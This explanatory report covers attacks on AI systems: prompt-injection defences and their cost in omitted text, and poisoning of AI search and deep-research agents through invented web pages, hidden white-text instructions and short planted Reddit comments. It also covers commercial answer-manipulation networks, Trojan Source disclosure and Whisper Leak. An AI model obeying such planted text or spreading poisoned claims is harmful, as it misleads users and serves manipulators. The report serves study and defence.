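Stronger defences try to make the model treat the text as data. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers to the real task over answers to the planted one. ASIDE and ISE change the model's design so that it processes instructions and data differently, and DefensiveTokens adds a few special tokens to the prompt. Hermon and colleagues tested all four on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with translation, editing and two tasks about names in a text. They counted how often the model answered the planted question and how often it left the question out instead of handling it as text.

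| Defence | Obeyed | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% |

Every defence made the model follow hidden instructions less often but omit more of the text. Most tests of prompt injection count only how often the model follows the instructions, so a translator that silently dropped sentences would look secure.

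Hermon and colleagues also worked out when a system should drop a suspicious passage, if its only choices are to drop it or process it. Let α be the probability that the passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack and C_fid the cost of losing a harmless passage. Dropping it is better when

α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec)

If losing a sentence does a translation service's users nine times as much harm as obeying a planted one, the service should drop a passage only when it is more than 90% sure of an attack. For an assistant that can make payments, a successful attack might do 99 times as much harm as a lost sentence, so the assistant should drop any passage it thinks is more than 1% likely to be an attack. A company that used the same threshold in both products would set it wrong for at least one of them.

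Further training can reduce the trade-off. The researchers trained the SecAlign model to prefer handling the planted question as text over omitting it, and omitting it over obeying it. On new examples of the tasks used in this training, omissions fell from 17.7% to 9.2%, and the model never obeyed. On editing, which the extra training did not include, omissions fell from 53.5% to 16.8%. But the planted questions were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adjusted them after each failure would probably do better.

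The NCSC recommends limiting what the system can do, so that a model reading a stranger's text has no more privileges than the stranger. This safeguard is outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. A translation service with no access to accounts already comes close to this limit.

Google could also check whether the output looks like a translation, as Haines suggests. Translate's Classic model could help, because it did not follow the requests. Software could compare its translation with Gemini's and flag any sentence that appears in only one. The wording would often differ, since Google introduced Gemini to handle idioms better, but an added answer or a missing line would still stand out. A changed price might too, if the software also compared numbers.

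## False web pages repeated by AI search answers

An ordinary web article containing a false claim can mislead an AI search engine, even without altered characters or hidden instructions.

### One article about hot dogs

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It ranked him first, citing the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which he had invented. The other reporters on the list were either made up or real people who had let him use their names. Within a day, Google's Gemini chatbot, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated his claim. Only Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

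Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means making pages rank higher in search results. She had told him that the problem was already widespread. He then found examples on serious subjects. In *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a Scientific American interview, he said that AI answers about a medical product had drawn on a fake study a company put online, and that AI financial advice had drawn on sponsored articles. ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation* quotes him as saying he found biased answers on health and personal finance in ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI results.

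Germain also cited a study of questions about the "best" product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

Germain published a second invented article, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the host searched Google for the subject during the interview, the AI Overview named a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who doesn't exist. But when Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival hot-dog ranking with herself at the top, the AI she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks his claim had more support by then, because several blog posts had repeated it, as had his own BBC article, which said it was false.

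### Why one page can settle a question

A language model can answer a question about Plato from its training data, in which many texts agree. When its training data doesn't cover a question, the answer depends on the few pages the search retrieves. Almost nobody had written about hot-dog eating among technology reporters, so the search engine had nothing better to rank above Germain's page. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* pointed out that hardly anyone had searched for the subject either.

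A list of links might have included the same page, but readers would have seen that the ranking came from the winner's own website. An AI Overview states the claim in its own words and adds the source as a reference, which many people never open. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%.

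Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 trending queries to Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The websites cited in Overviews were more credible on average than the other results on the first page, but 29.8% of them did not appear on that page.

The researchers also split the Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The sources contradicted 4.1% of the claims, and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. This check would not catch the hot-dog answer, because that answer matched its source.

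Google's products also differ in which pages they use. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared the sources used by Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries. The average overlap was below 0.2, where 1 means identical. A company that checks only ordinary search results could easily miss a false page that affects the AI answers.

### Experiments with planted pages

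Two years before Germain's article, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) at ETH Zurich tested whether a page could make an AI search engine prefer one product to another. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, they put 50 pages for fictitious products on their own website and asked Bing's chatbot and Perplexity, an AI search engine, for recommendations. Some pages contained an instruction in tiny white type to recommend only that page's product.

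Without an attack, Bing always recommended both of two comparable fictitious cameras. When one page contained the hidden instruction, Bing recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. The attacker gained mainly because Bing dropped the competitor. In a second test, fictitious cameras competed with real ones from companies such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended the fictitious cameras in 34.0% of cases without the attack and 59.4% with it, slightly above the 57.9% for the real ones.

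Some pages succeeded without giving the model an order. Sometimes greeting Bing by name and praising the product was enough. Wording that closely matched the user's question also helped. When the user asked for the best camera, a page claiming to sell the best camera to buy was the only one mentioned in 36% of answers, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings. A filter that removed every hidden instruction would therefore not stop all of these pages.

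Competitors have a reason to copy a successful attack. When four products competed, each seller did better by attacking, no matter how many others did. But when several attacked at once, all their products were recommended less often than if nobody had attacked. Nestaas and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone's best individual choice makes the whole group worse off. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models Perplexity offered, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

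In the main tests, the researchers told the chatbots to look for products on their website, so the pages skipped the difficult step of competing for a place in the search results. They later placed a hidden note on their laboratory's GitHub page, which already ranked highly for the laboratory's name, and the note affected ordinary searches too. They reported the attacks to the companies in March 2024 and published after 90 days. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and said it was building more protections.

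An attacker can add a comment to a page that search engines already favour instead of promoting a new one. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a long report. They asked three open-source agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. The agents searched widely but kept returning to the same few Reddit threads and videos.

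The researchers chose the page that each agent retrieved most often for a topic. They then intercepted the search results and added about 13 words recommending an invented product or business, without changing the real web page. The probability that a report names the invented product is

P(named) = P(page retrieved) × P(named, given that the page was retrieved)

| Agent | Page retrieved | Product named, if retrieved | Product named, all runs |
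|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38% to 51% success rate in the paper's abstract covers only runs that retrieved the page. Across all runs the rate was 22% to 37%, which is still high for 13 words. All three agents wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer systems may be harder to fool. Results also varied by subject. In runs that retrieved the page, the agents named an invented roadside assistance company 45% to 100% of the time and an invented cryptocurrency at most 30% of the time.

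After the researchers released a draft, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements said people were already trying this on their forums. Zhang and colleagues then put 460 supplement questions to Co-STORM, which recommended a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports.

In April 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues published harmless false claims on the open web for commercial systems to find by themselves, which neither of the other studies did (*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, 2026). They first recorded which sites ten AI search services cited most, then opened ordinary accounts on sites where the public could post. They published 27 articles across nine of these sites and asked the services related questions every day for a week. Each article contained made-up names or figures, so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer.

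The table counts answers from the day each service first cited one of the articles.

| Subject of the articles | Services that cited them | Answers that cited them | Answers with planted details |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| An opinion on a familiar subject | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| An invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

The services used the false articles most for the invented concept, which no other pages covered. Eight services, including ChatGPT and Google's AI search, cited the articles. The planted details almost disappeared from answers about the familiar subject, which already had plenty of coverage. The invented product was also new, but the questions asked for recommendations, so real products could compete with it. These figures leave out the days before the first citation. Over the whole week, only 17.5% of answers cited the articles.

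The choice of site also mattered. In a separate test, the services cited none of 40 posts on the researchers' own WordPress site in a week, but they did cite single posts on sites they already favoured. Germain's personal site worked within a day, so a personal site can succeed, but his result is a poor guide to what an unknown website can do.

The researchers deleted all 27 articles after eleven days. Some services kept citing them until the test ended four days later. Deleting a false page may therefore not remove it from AI search answers immediately.

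### Articles for sale

People were poisoning search results long before AI answers. Some broke into reputable websites and added advertisements, and others built networks of sites that linked to each other. *Into the Dark*, a paper from the 2024 USENIX Security conference, describes spammers who exploit the search boxes on other people's websites. Many sites print a visitor's search terms on the results page, so a spammer can search for the text of an advertisement and get a search engine to index the resulting page under a trusted web address. Earlier studies of Chinese search results found that most such spam promoted gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies.

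Agencies now sell a similar service for AI answers, called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Liu and colleagues paid $14 to one agency to promote an invented research technique. In less than half an hour, the agency published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. Within the next hour, Doubao, an assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, cited one of the posts and repeated the made-up terms.

The largest study of this trade is *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid an agency to publish two articles about a fictitious company, which revealed two of the agency's accounts. They then searched for the other clients named in those accounts' articles, found more accounts promoting them, and repeated the process. They counted an account as part of the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as using the same titles as other accounts or promoting the same client on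 the same day. In total, they attributed 466,357 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms.

Most of the articles advertised ordinary goods and services, including health products and finance. On Bilibili, a Chinese video site that also hosts articles, the typical account had nine followers. The articles could reach the public through search engines and AI assistants without regular readers.

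In October 2026 the researchers asked nine assistants nine shopping questions and traced the pages the assistants cited. They counted in three ways. The strict count includes only pages by accounts in the network. The extended count adds copies on other sites and matching bylines. The broad count adds every page that names the client in question, including genuine coverage.

| Assistant | Strict | Extended | Broad |
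|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin (Baidu) | 18% | 22% | 38% |
| Gemini | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2% | 3% | 13% |
| Google AI Mode | 0% | 5% | 13% |
| All nine, counting each page once | 4.5% | 7.2% | 20% |

Baidu's assistant was the most exposed, mainly because it often cited Baijiahao, a publishing platform Baidu also owns. Other companies' assistants reached the network mostly through copies of its articles elsewhere.

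These citations don't prove that the articles worked. In a second test with 14 clients, answers named the client 52% of the time and the leading brand in its category 68% of the time. But clients with more articles did not appear more often, and some were already well known. Independent information also limited the articles' effect. When the researchers asked whether a stock-advisory company was reliable, 19 of 25 answers mentioned a penalty from its regulator, even though the network had published articles defending clients.

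### What Google's rule covers

Google changed its search spam policy on 15 May 2026, three months after Germain's experiment. Google had previously defined spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". The new definition also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google described the change as clarifying that the policies apply to all of Google Search, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reported that Google said it already enforced these rules.

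Google's existing rules covered some of the methods in these studies more clearly than others. They already banned white text on a white background, which the ETH Zurich experiment used, and mass-producing pages to manipulate rankings. But the rule against borrowing another site's reputation exempts forums and other sites designed for public posts. The rule on link spam mentions forum comments that contain links, but the 13 words in the Reddit experiment needed no link. The new sentence at least brings comments without links within the definition if the writer meant to manipulate an AI answer.

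A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from Google's results. That penalty is a serious threat to a company that puts itself first in a "best of" list on its own website, because it probably depends on Google for customers, but it matters much less to an agency with thousands of disposable accounts. Google would also have to find the offending pages. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* points out that Google has announced rules before it had software that could enforce them at scale. The rule applies only to Google Search, so it doesn't protect users of ChatGPT, which also repeated the hot-dog claim.

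China offers some evidence of how publishers respond to pressure. In March 2026 a national television programme showed a GEO service getting assistants to recommend a fictitious product, and regulators began a campaign against the practice. Tang and colleagues found that the number of accounts publishing promotional articles each month did not fall after the broadcast, but the style of the articles changed. The share of promotional articles on Bilibili with rankings in their titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. One bicycle brand's campaign switched within days from ranking articles to supposed corrections, which called such rankings misleading and gave the brand's "real" position. The timing fits an attempt to avoid scrutiny, but the researchers could not rule out that clients wanted different articles.

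In the October test, Google's AI answers still cited pages from a paid network, five months after the policy change. Tang and colleagues did not run the same questions before May, so the test can't show whether the rule helped. The questions concerned Chinese brands, so English-language results may differ. The bicycle brand's articles called it the "king" of a group of makers, and Gemini repeated this claim. More encouragingly, AI Overviews gave the title to an established rival and attributed the brand's claim to commercial promotion.

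### Changing how the system chooses sources

A provider can also change how its system treats the pages it retrieves, without identifying or punishing anyone. Tang and colleagues recommend merging near-identical articles before the model writes its answer, so that twenty copies count as one source. They also suggest considering the history of the account that published a page as well as the site's reputation. These measures would have caught much of the network's output, but not Germain's article, which was a single page by a real journalist.

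For a case like his, the system would need to detect that its whole answer depended on one page and that the page's author was also the winner. It could then name the source in the answer or show only links. Google already withholds Overviews when it lacks confidence in the quality of the answer, and could do the same here. Users would lose some correct answers, because many accurate facts about small businesses and local events also appear on only one page.

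Another approach has the model classify its sources before using them. The defence in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) gives the model a library of past experience with manipulated pages. The model marks each search result as usable, suspicious or unusable, and may use a suspicious page only as a fallback. A manipulated page marked suspicious could still be used if it is the only source on its subject.

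Software that looks for strange writing is unlikely to help. Zhang and colleagues tested three detectors that measure how predictable a text is, since older attacks on retrieval systems often used garbled words. The planted recommendations were more fluent than ordinary Reddit comments, so a filter that removed odd text would have deleted the real comments first. Comparing manipulated reports with normal ones didn't work either, because they differed by only a sentence or two.

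The researchers also tried excluding Reddit, YouTube, Wikipedia and five other sites where the public can post. This stops attacks through those sites, but the agent loses the advice of people who have used a product or dealt with a company. The researchers conclude that blocking makes reports worse, although the average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They suspect the score is a poor measure of what readers lose.

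On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations in Gemini's deep research reports led to such sites, compared with 0.4% in OpenAI's.

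## One family of flaws reported to 23 suppliers

Germain exposed the weakness of AI search answers in a news story. Security researchers more often tell the company privately before publishing, and the Cambridge team behind the encoding attacks did so twice in 2021. They warned four suppliers of language systems that altered characters could corrupt a model's output. They also warned nineteen suppliers of programming tools that some of the same characters could disguise program code. About half of the nineteen had promised repairs by the end of 2021. Google was the only language supplier that had acted by May 2022.

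### The same characters in program code

A compiler turns source code, which programmers write as text, into instructions for a computer. Most programming languages allow comments, which the compiler skips, and strings, which it treats as data. Both can contain direction-control characters. Boucher and Anderson's *Trojan Source* showed that an attacker can use these characters to make the code a person sees differ from the code the compiler processes.

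In one example, a short Python program should take 50 from Alice's bank balance of 100. A reviewer sees a harmless comment that contains the word "return". In the stored order, "return" comes just after the comment, so it runs as an instruction and the program stops before subtracting anything, leaving the balance at 100.

This matters most for open-source software, because many projects accept code from strangers and rely on human reviewers to catch anything malicious. In a variant that uses homoglyphs, an attacker could write a second version of the function hashPassword, with one look-alike letter in its name, that leaks the password before hashing it.

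Boucher and Anderson had the idea on 26 June 2021, while working on the attacks on language models. The attack worked in almost every modern programming language they tried, including C, Java, JavaScript and Python. The most common code editors displayed the altered code without any warning, as did the websites where programmers store and review code.

### Thirteen first reports

Between 25 July and 4 August, the researchers sent a two-page summary with suggested repairs to thirteen companies and open-source organisations. They planned to publish on 1 November, 99 days after the first report.

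Five of the thirteen paid an outside firm to receive reports. Four used HackerOne and one used BugCrowd. These firms compare each report with a scope set by the client, pass on the ones that fit and handle any bounty. The other eight ran their own channels, which were web forms, encrypted email or, in one case, ordinary email.

The outside firms often replied within hours, but quickly closed many reports as no threat. Boucher found that they were good at recognising well-known flaws that are easy to demonstrate, but poor at judging new ones. An engineer later told him that clients struggle to define a scope, so a new kind of flaw is likely to fall outside it.

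The researchers got past the screeners by asking on the platform's discussion board for a full-time employee of the client company to read the report. Employees usually decided that it was relevant. Some companies that ran their own channels also stalled or ignored the report. In those cases, the researchers asked people they knew inside the company to look at it, which usually worked too.

Part of the problem is how much work it takes to handle reports. *The platformization of cybersecurity uncovering articulation work in bug bounty platforms* draws on interviews with 13 managers of bounty programmes, whose tasks included coping with many reports and finding the person in the company responsible for the affected system. It was hard to tell who was responsible for fixing Trojan Source because it involved a text standard, a compiler and an editor, often from different organisations.

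### One message board, one deadline and two CVEs

Answering questions from thirteen organisations through separate emails and web forms soon became a full-time job. On 9 September the researchers asked the coordination centre CERT/CC for help. It accepted the case the same day and opened a private message board where the suppliers could also talk to each other.

CERT/CC also brought in more suppliers. Boucher's dissertation gives a total of 19 including these additions, but his paper with Anderson counts three in addition to 19. *Compilers permit Unicode control and homoglyph characters* (Yarbrough, 2021), CERT/CC's public note on the flaw, lists 16 suppliers and the date each was notified. Nine were notified on 27 September, five weeks before publication, three on 26 October, and the security company Snyk on 2 November, the day after publication. Some of these suppliers had probably heard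 from the researchers earlier.

Open-source projects were harder to warn in secret, because many expect people to report problems in public. GCC, a widely used compiler for C and C++, advertised no confidential channel. Boucher found that the best way to reach such projects was through companies that sell open-source operating systems, such as Red Hat, whose employees contribute to the same projects and can prepare repairs privately. On 18 October the researchers also wrote to a closed mailing list for the security teams of 21 operating systems. The list allows embargoes of up to 14 days, so this one ended on 1 November, the same day as the main embargo.

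On the same day, the researchers requested two CVEs, one for direction-control characters and one for homoglyphs. They had hoped that one of the several suppliers with the authority to issue CVEs would do so, but none did. Boucher thinks companies are reluctant to attach their name to a flaw that affects a whole industry. MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE system, issued both numbers within the day. It requires little more than a correctly formatted email and doesn't seem to judge whether the flaw is real, but suppliers paid noticeably more attention once the researchers added the numbers to their messages. By then 85 of the 99 days had passed.

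The flaws mostly stayed secret during the embargo, although two recipients experimented with the technique in public. The researchers sent drafts of the paper to two security blogs and a technology news site two days early, then opened a website at midnight on 1 November. It had 38,888 visitors in the first 48 hours.

### Who paid for the report

Nine of the first thirteen recipients ran bug bounty programmes, and five of them paid. The payments were $525, $1,337, $1,370, $3,000 and $5,000, a total of $11,232. Two of the five had first refused because the flaw did not fit their programme. Two organisations that the researchers told later also had programmes, but neither paid.

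Commercial firms were more likely to pay than non-profit projects, with a correlation of 0.46 across 19 organisations. With so few organisations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.75, so this is weak evidence about how firms and non-profits differ.

The payments also gave researchers a reason to avoid joint disclosure. As far as Boucher knows, no major company pays bounties for flaws reported through CERT/CC, so researchers who want the money do better to report to each paying company separately and delay telling everyone else. Bounty programmes also usually restrict whom a researcher may tell while the company works on a repair. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* (2022), the researchers' summary of their paper on the disclosure, calls the conflict between bounties and joint disclosure "potentially dangerous". The researchers recommend that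 companies pay for jointly disclosed flaws too, which would also benefit the companies because they use each other's software.

### Who patched and who refused

By publication day, all nineteen suppliers had confirmed receiving the report, and nine had committed to a fix. The table covers the main products, including some whose makers acted later.

| Product | Response |
|---|---|
| GitHub (code website) | Shows a warning and can reveal direction-control characters |
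| Bitbucket (code website) | Displays direction-control characters as visible codes |
| GitLab (code website) | Marks direction-control characters and suspect homoglyphs |
| Visual Studio Code (editor) | Marks direction-control characters and suspect homoglyphs |
| Emacs (editor) | Highlights suspected misuse of direction-control characters |
| Rust (language) | Added alerts for direction-control characters; already had them for homoglyphs |
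| GCC (compiler) | Added a warning, on by default |
| LLVM (compiler system) | Added checks to a separate tool that programmers can choose to run |
| Julia (language) | Banned the dangerous pattern, although nobody had told its makers in advance |
| Python (language) | Said a future version might deal with it |
| Go and C# (languages) | Made no commitment |
| Java and Node.js | Refused |

Oracle, which maintains Java, replied that the report described code written to confuse reviewers rather than a fault in Java. Its Java team does not make review tools, so it said it could do little and closed the report as "Not a Bug".

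The makers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, said it has to accept these characters because the JavaScript standard requires support for them. They added that Node.js may load a file while a program is already running, when it is too late for a warning to help much. They advised programmers to scan their files beforehand. LLVM's developers kept their checks out of the compiler because the checks would have slowed it down.

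An attack succeeds only if neither the language nor the editor blocks it, so the language and editor teams could each claim that the other should act. Some argued that a compiler's job is to compile, and that separate tools should check for suspicious code. Boucher and Anderson replied that most C compilers already warn about gets, a notoriously unsafe function, and could warn about these characters in the same way.

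The overlap also limited the damage when a supplier refused to act. A programmer who reviews Java code on GitHub now sees a warning, although Oracle changed nothing. The Unicode Consortium has since convened a group of experts on source code, according to slides that USENIX published in 2023. New guidance from the consortium could lead languages to adopt the same rules, but Boucher expected this to take several years.

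### The four language suppliers

The researchers reported the attacks on language systems differently, by telling contacts at the affected companies and proposing defences. They did not submit the flaws to bounty programmes because they assumed these would not cover machine learning. Boucher's account mentions no embargo or CVE for these reports, and no message board where the companies could discuss them.

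| | Programming tools | Language systems |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 19 | 4 |
| First contact | Mostly official channels | Personal contacts |
| Embargo | 99 days | None mentioned |
| CVEs | 2 | None mentioned |
| Bounties | $11,232 from 5 suppliers | None sought |
| Result | 9 had promised repairs by November 2021 | 1 had acted by May 2022 |

On 26 May 2022 the researchers compared the two cases in a keynote that Boucher lists in *Talks* with the subtitle "Invisible Hacks and Reluctant Patching". By then only Google had done anything about the language systems. When the video came out later that year, the researchers wrote on Light Blue Touchpaper that they had heard Microsoft was working on a fix. They called the difference between the two groups a "responsibility gap".

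Boucher's dissertation, submitted in December 2023, still names Google as the only exception. Google Translate had apparently become robust against homoglyphs and invisible characters, but attacks using direction-control characters, as in the altered payment message, still worked. Most of the code websites and editors had dealt with direction-control characters before homoglyphs or invisible characters.

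The researchers don't name the other two language suppliers. They had tested models from Facebook, IBM and Hugging Face as well as the commercial services, so the two were probably among those three. Facebook and IBM had published their models for others to download and run. A company may see little reason to repair such a model, and a repair would reach only the people who downloaded it again. If the comparison covers only live commercial services, it is between Google, which had acted, and Microsoft, which had started to act.

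### Retraining, press coverage and professional culture

On Light Blue Touchpaper, the researchers suggested three possible causes of the gap: the cost and delay of rebuilding large models, a lack of press interest, and cultural differences between C programmers and data scientists. Boucher later added that people expect less dependability from machine learning and that both the technology and its market are immature.

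The cost of retraining explains little about the simplest repairs, because they clean the text before it reaches the model. Providers also run the software on their own machines, so one update protects every user, whereas compiler makers have to wait for programmers to install the new version. However, a translation service has to test any cleaning rule on many languages.

The toolmakers also had an easier job, because they usually only had to warn someone. GitHub can show a banner and leave the decision to a programmer who understands code. A tourist or shopper who sees a warning in a translator can't solve the problem, and many requests come from other software with nobody watching. This difference in difficulty may have mattered more than the cost of training.

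*The Register*, *Gizmodo*, *ZDNet* and others wrote about Trojan Source, while the attacks on language systems got much less attention. But the nine suppliers had promised repairs before any of this coverage appeared, as Krebs on Security (2021), the first outlet to report the flaw, already gave the figure of nine. The suppliers may still have expected bad publicity on a date they knew in advance. Coverage probably helped most with suppliers the researchers had not told about the flaw, such as the makers of Julia.

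The researchers submitted the Trojan Source paper to the same conference that accepted the paper on language systems. A conference chair allowed them to go public during the review, but the reviewers rejected the paper, citing the loss of anonymity as one reason. A different conference later accepted it. Academics who study language systems face the same anonymity rules, which may discourage them from seeking publicity.

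The cultural explanation is the hardest to test. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language systems and found that coordinated disclosure was not widely adopted. In ordinary computer security, the practice is established and brings researchers money and prestige. Some of the 80 papers probably described attacks on models with no company to notify, so a low rate of disclosure doesn't always show neglect. The survey also covers the academics who find flaws, while the gap to be explained is among the engineers who repair them.

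The Cambridge researchers followed both customs, giving the toolmakers a formal report with a deadline and the language suppliers an informal notice. If culture played a part, it affected how people reported the flaws as well as how companies responded.

The responses of companies that appear in both groups also make it less likely that the difference is cultural, with data scientists generally slower than programmers. Microsoft's GitHub and Visual Studio Code both had defences soon after publication, but Microsoft made no commitment for its programming language C#, and its translator lagged behind. Google updated its translator but made no commitment for its programming language Go, which is the opposite of what we would expect if data scientists were slower.

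### Deadlines, identifiers and harm

The way the researchers reported the two flaws may explain as much as the suppliers' attitudes do. Boucher considers the countdown to publication the key part of a disclosure, because it pushes companies to repair their software quickly. CERT/CC's note gives some support for this. It dates the replies of six suppliers, and four fall between 30 October and 4 November, around the end of the embargo. But CERT/CC was also preparing to publish its note on 9 November, which may have prompted some of the replies.

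Studies of other kinds of flaw suggest that private reports without this pressure often achieve little. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined the internet-facing systems of 129 organisations. In March 2026 the researchers sent private reports covering 40 of them. Eight months later, about half of the serious problems had been fixed, whether or not the organisation had received a report. The single email had no visible effect, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

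For *The Tragedy of Convenience* (2026), researchers reported that services were exposing users' data through links in text messages. They got no response about 132 of the web domains involved and could not reach anyone about another 27. One provider assumed the report was a scam. Another's published encryption key for reports had expired almost three years earlier. Silence from three of four language suppliers is therefore not unusual, and the response to Trojan Source may be the exception that needs explaining.

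Personal contacts are a better route than an unexpected email. When official channels failed during the Trojan Source disclosure, contacts inside the companies usually moved the process forward. Contacts at the language suppliers had the same kind of access, but Boucher describes no deadline they could have used to persuade their colleagues.

The lack of a CVE probably mattered less. The toolmakers got their CVE numbers only two weeks before publication, after months of discussion. The researchers obtained those numbers by filing against the Unicode standard, and MITRE doesn't seem to judge such requests, so they might have been able to do the same for the language systems, which process the same characters.

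People also disagreed about how much harm Trojan Source could do. The security company Rapid7 subtitled its *Trojan Source CVE-2021-42572* (2021) "No Panic Necessary". TechTarget reported that critics said programmers had known for years that code could be hidden this way. In a mailing-list exchange preserved in Openwall's *Re* (2021), Jan Engelhardt called the attack "Not so novel" and pointed to a picture that had circulated by 2018. Perry Metzger asked why so many compilers were vulnerable if everyone had known.

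There was also no sign that criminals were using the flaw in program code. At the researchers' request, GitHub searched more than a billion changes that programmers submitted in 2021 and found 2,096 files with the suspicious pattern. Of these results, 98.8% were innocent. The rest included code that programmers had deliberately made hard to read, and the experiments by the two recipients. By contrast, spammers and phishers were already using invisible characters against email filters. The evidence of real attacks was therefore stronger for software that reads human language, where suppliers did less.

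The kind of harm may matter more than the proof. A hidden flaw in widely used code can let an attacker into thousands of companies. Intruders had done this through a software supplier in the SolarWinds attack, which the industry was still dealing with in 2021. Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Krebs on Security that Trojan Source could make such attacks "much, much worse". A bad translation mostly harms the person who relies on it, who may never find out and is often not the provider's paying customer.

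Boucher and Anderson found that their most effective reports named specific products at risk. A company told that its product could spread malicious code knows which team has to respond, but a company told that its translator can be confused may not know whether the problem belongs to the security team or the machine learning team. Boucher saw the same kind of blame-shifting here as between the makers of programming languages and code editors, except that both teams could work for one company and nobody outside it could make the repair.

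### What four suppliers can show

*Talking Trojan* (2022) describes the disclosures to toolmakers as a natural experiment, meaning a comparison that arises without anyone setting it up. It compares firms with non-profits, and firms that handled reports themselves with firms that outsourced the work. These comparisons are reasonable because all the toolmakers received the same report under the same embargo. The comparison between toolmakers and language suppliers is much weaker, because the flaw, the reporting method, the deadline and the difficulty of the repair all differed.

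The numbers are also very small. One of the four language suppliers had acted, while nine of the nineteen toolmakers had promised to. If those ten suppliers were scattered at random among the 23, the language group would contain at most one of them about 40% of the time. Counting Microsoft would raise the language suppliers to two of four, slightly above the toolmakers' 47%.

Nine is probably too low for the toolmakers, since the researchers wrote in 2022 that most of the affected teams had taken action. But even if 15 of the 19 toolmakers had acted, the language group would have at most one supplier that had acted about 7% of the time by chance alone. These calculations also treat the 23 as separate suppliers, although Google and Microsoft belong to both groups.

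Timing is better evidence of a gap than the counts. The toolmakers made their promises within 99 days. More than two years after the reports to the language suppliers, Boucher could find only one partial repair. He could test the systems only from the outside, so he might have missed some changes, but the attacks he had reported still worked on widely used systems.

A fairer test would be to report one flaw to many language suppliers and toolmakers through the same channel, with the same deadline. The French study suggests a simpler design for a single industry, in which researchers give a deadline to only some suppliers, chosen at random, and check all of them again after the same number of months. Every supplier would have to receive a report, since withholding one would leave that supplier's users exposed.

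## How AI providers have answered reports since 2025

In 2025 two researchers at Microsoft came close to running such a test. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone watching a network could often tell what a person was discussing with a chatbot, even though the messages were encrypted. The flaw affected most large AI services, and the researchers began reporting it to the companies in June. Four providers fixed it between August and October. Others declined to fix it, and several never replied.

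### One leak, four repairs

A chatbot usually sends its answer in small pieces as the model produces them. Web encryption hides what each piece contains but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so an internet provider, or whoever runs the wifi in a café, can tell how long each piece was and when it arrived.

The researchers asked 28 models whether money laundering was legal, in 100 phrasings, and mixed these questions with thousands of unrelated ones. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using only the lengths and timings. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models, where guessing would score about 50%.

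A provider can obscure the pattern by adding a random amount of filler to each piece. The internet company Cloudflare did this in March 2024, after Roy Weiss and colleagues had used similar traffic to reconstruct plausible versions of chatbot answers. OpenAI and Microsoft did the same after the Whisper Leak report. On one model hosted by Microsoft, the filler lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but McDonald and Bar Or thought the remaining leak was probably too weak to exploit with current techniques.

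The researchers say they notified 28 providers. But they tested 28 models hosted by only 11 companies, so they may have counted models instead of companies. Four repairs would be a repair rate of one in seven if they notified 28 providers, and more than a third if they notified 11.

The paper doesn't name the companies that declined, some of which may have had good grounds. Google's and Amazon's models leaked much less than most, and the best attack scores against them were between 71% and 84%. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba already sent several tokens at a time, which hides some of the pattern.

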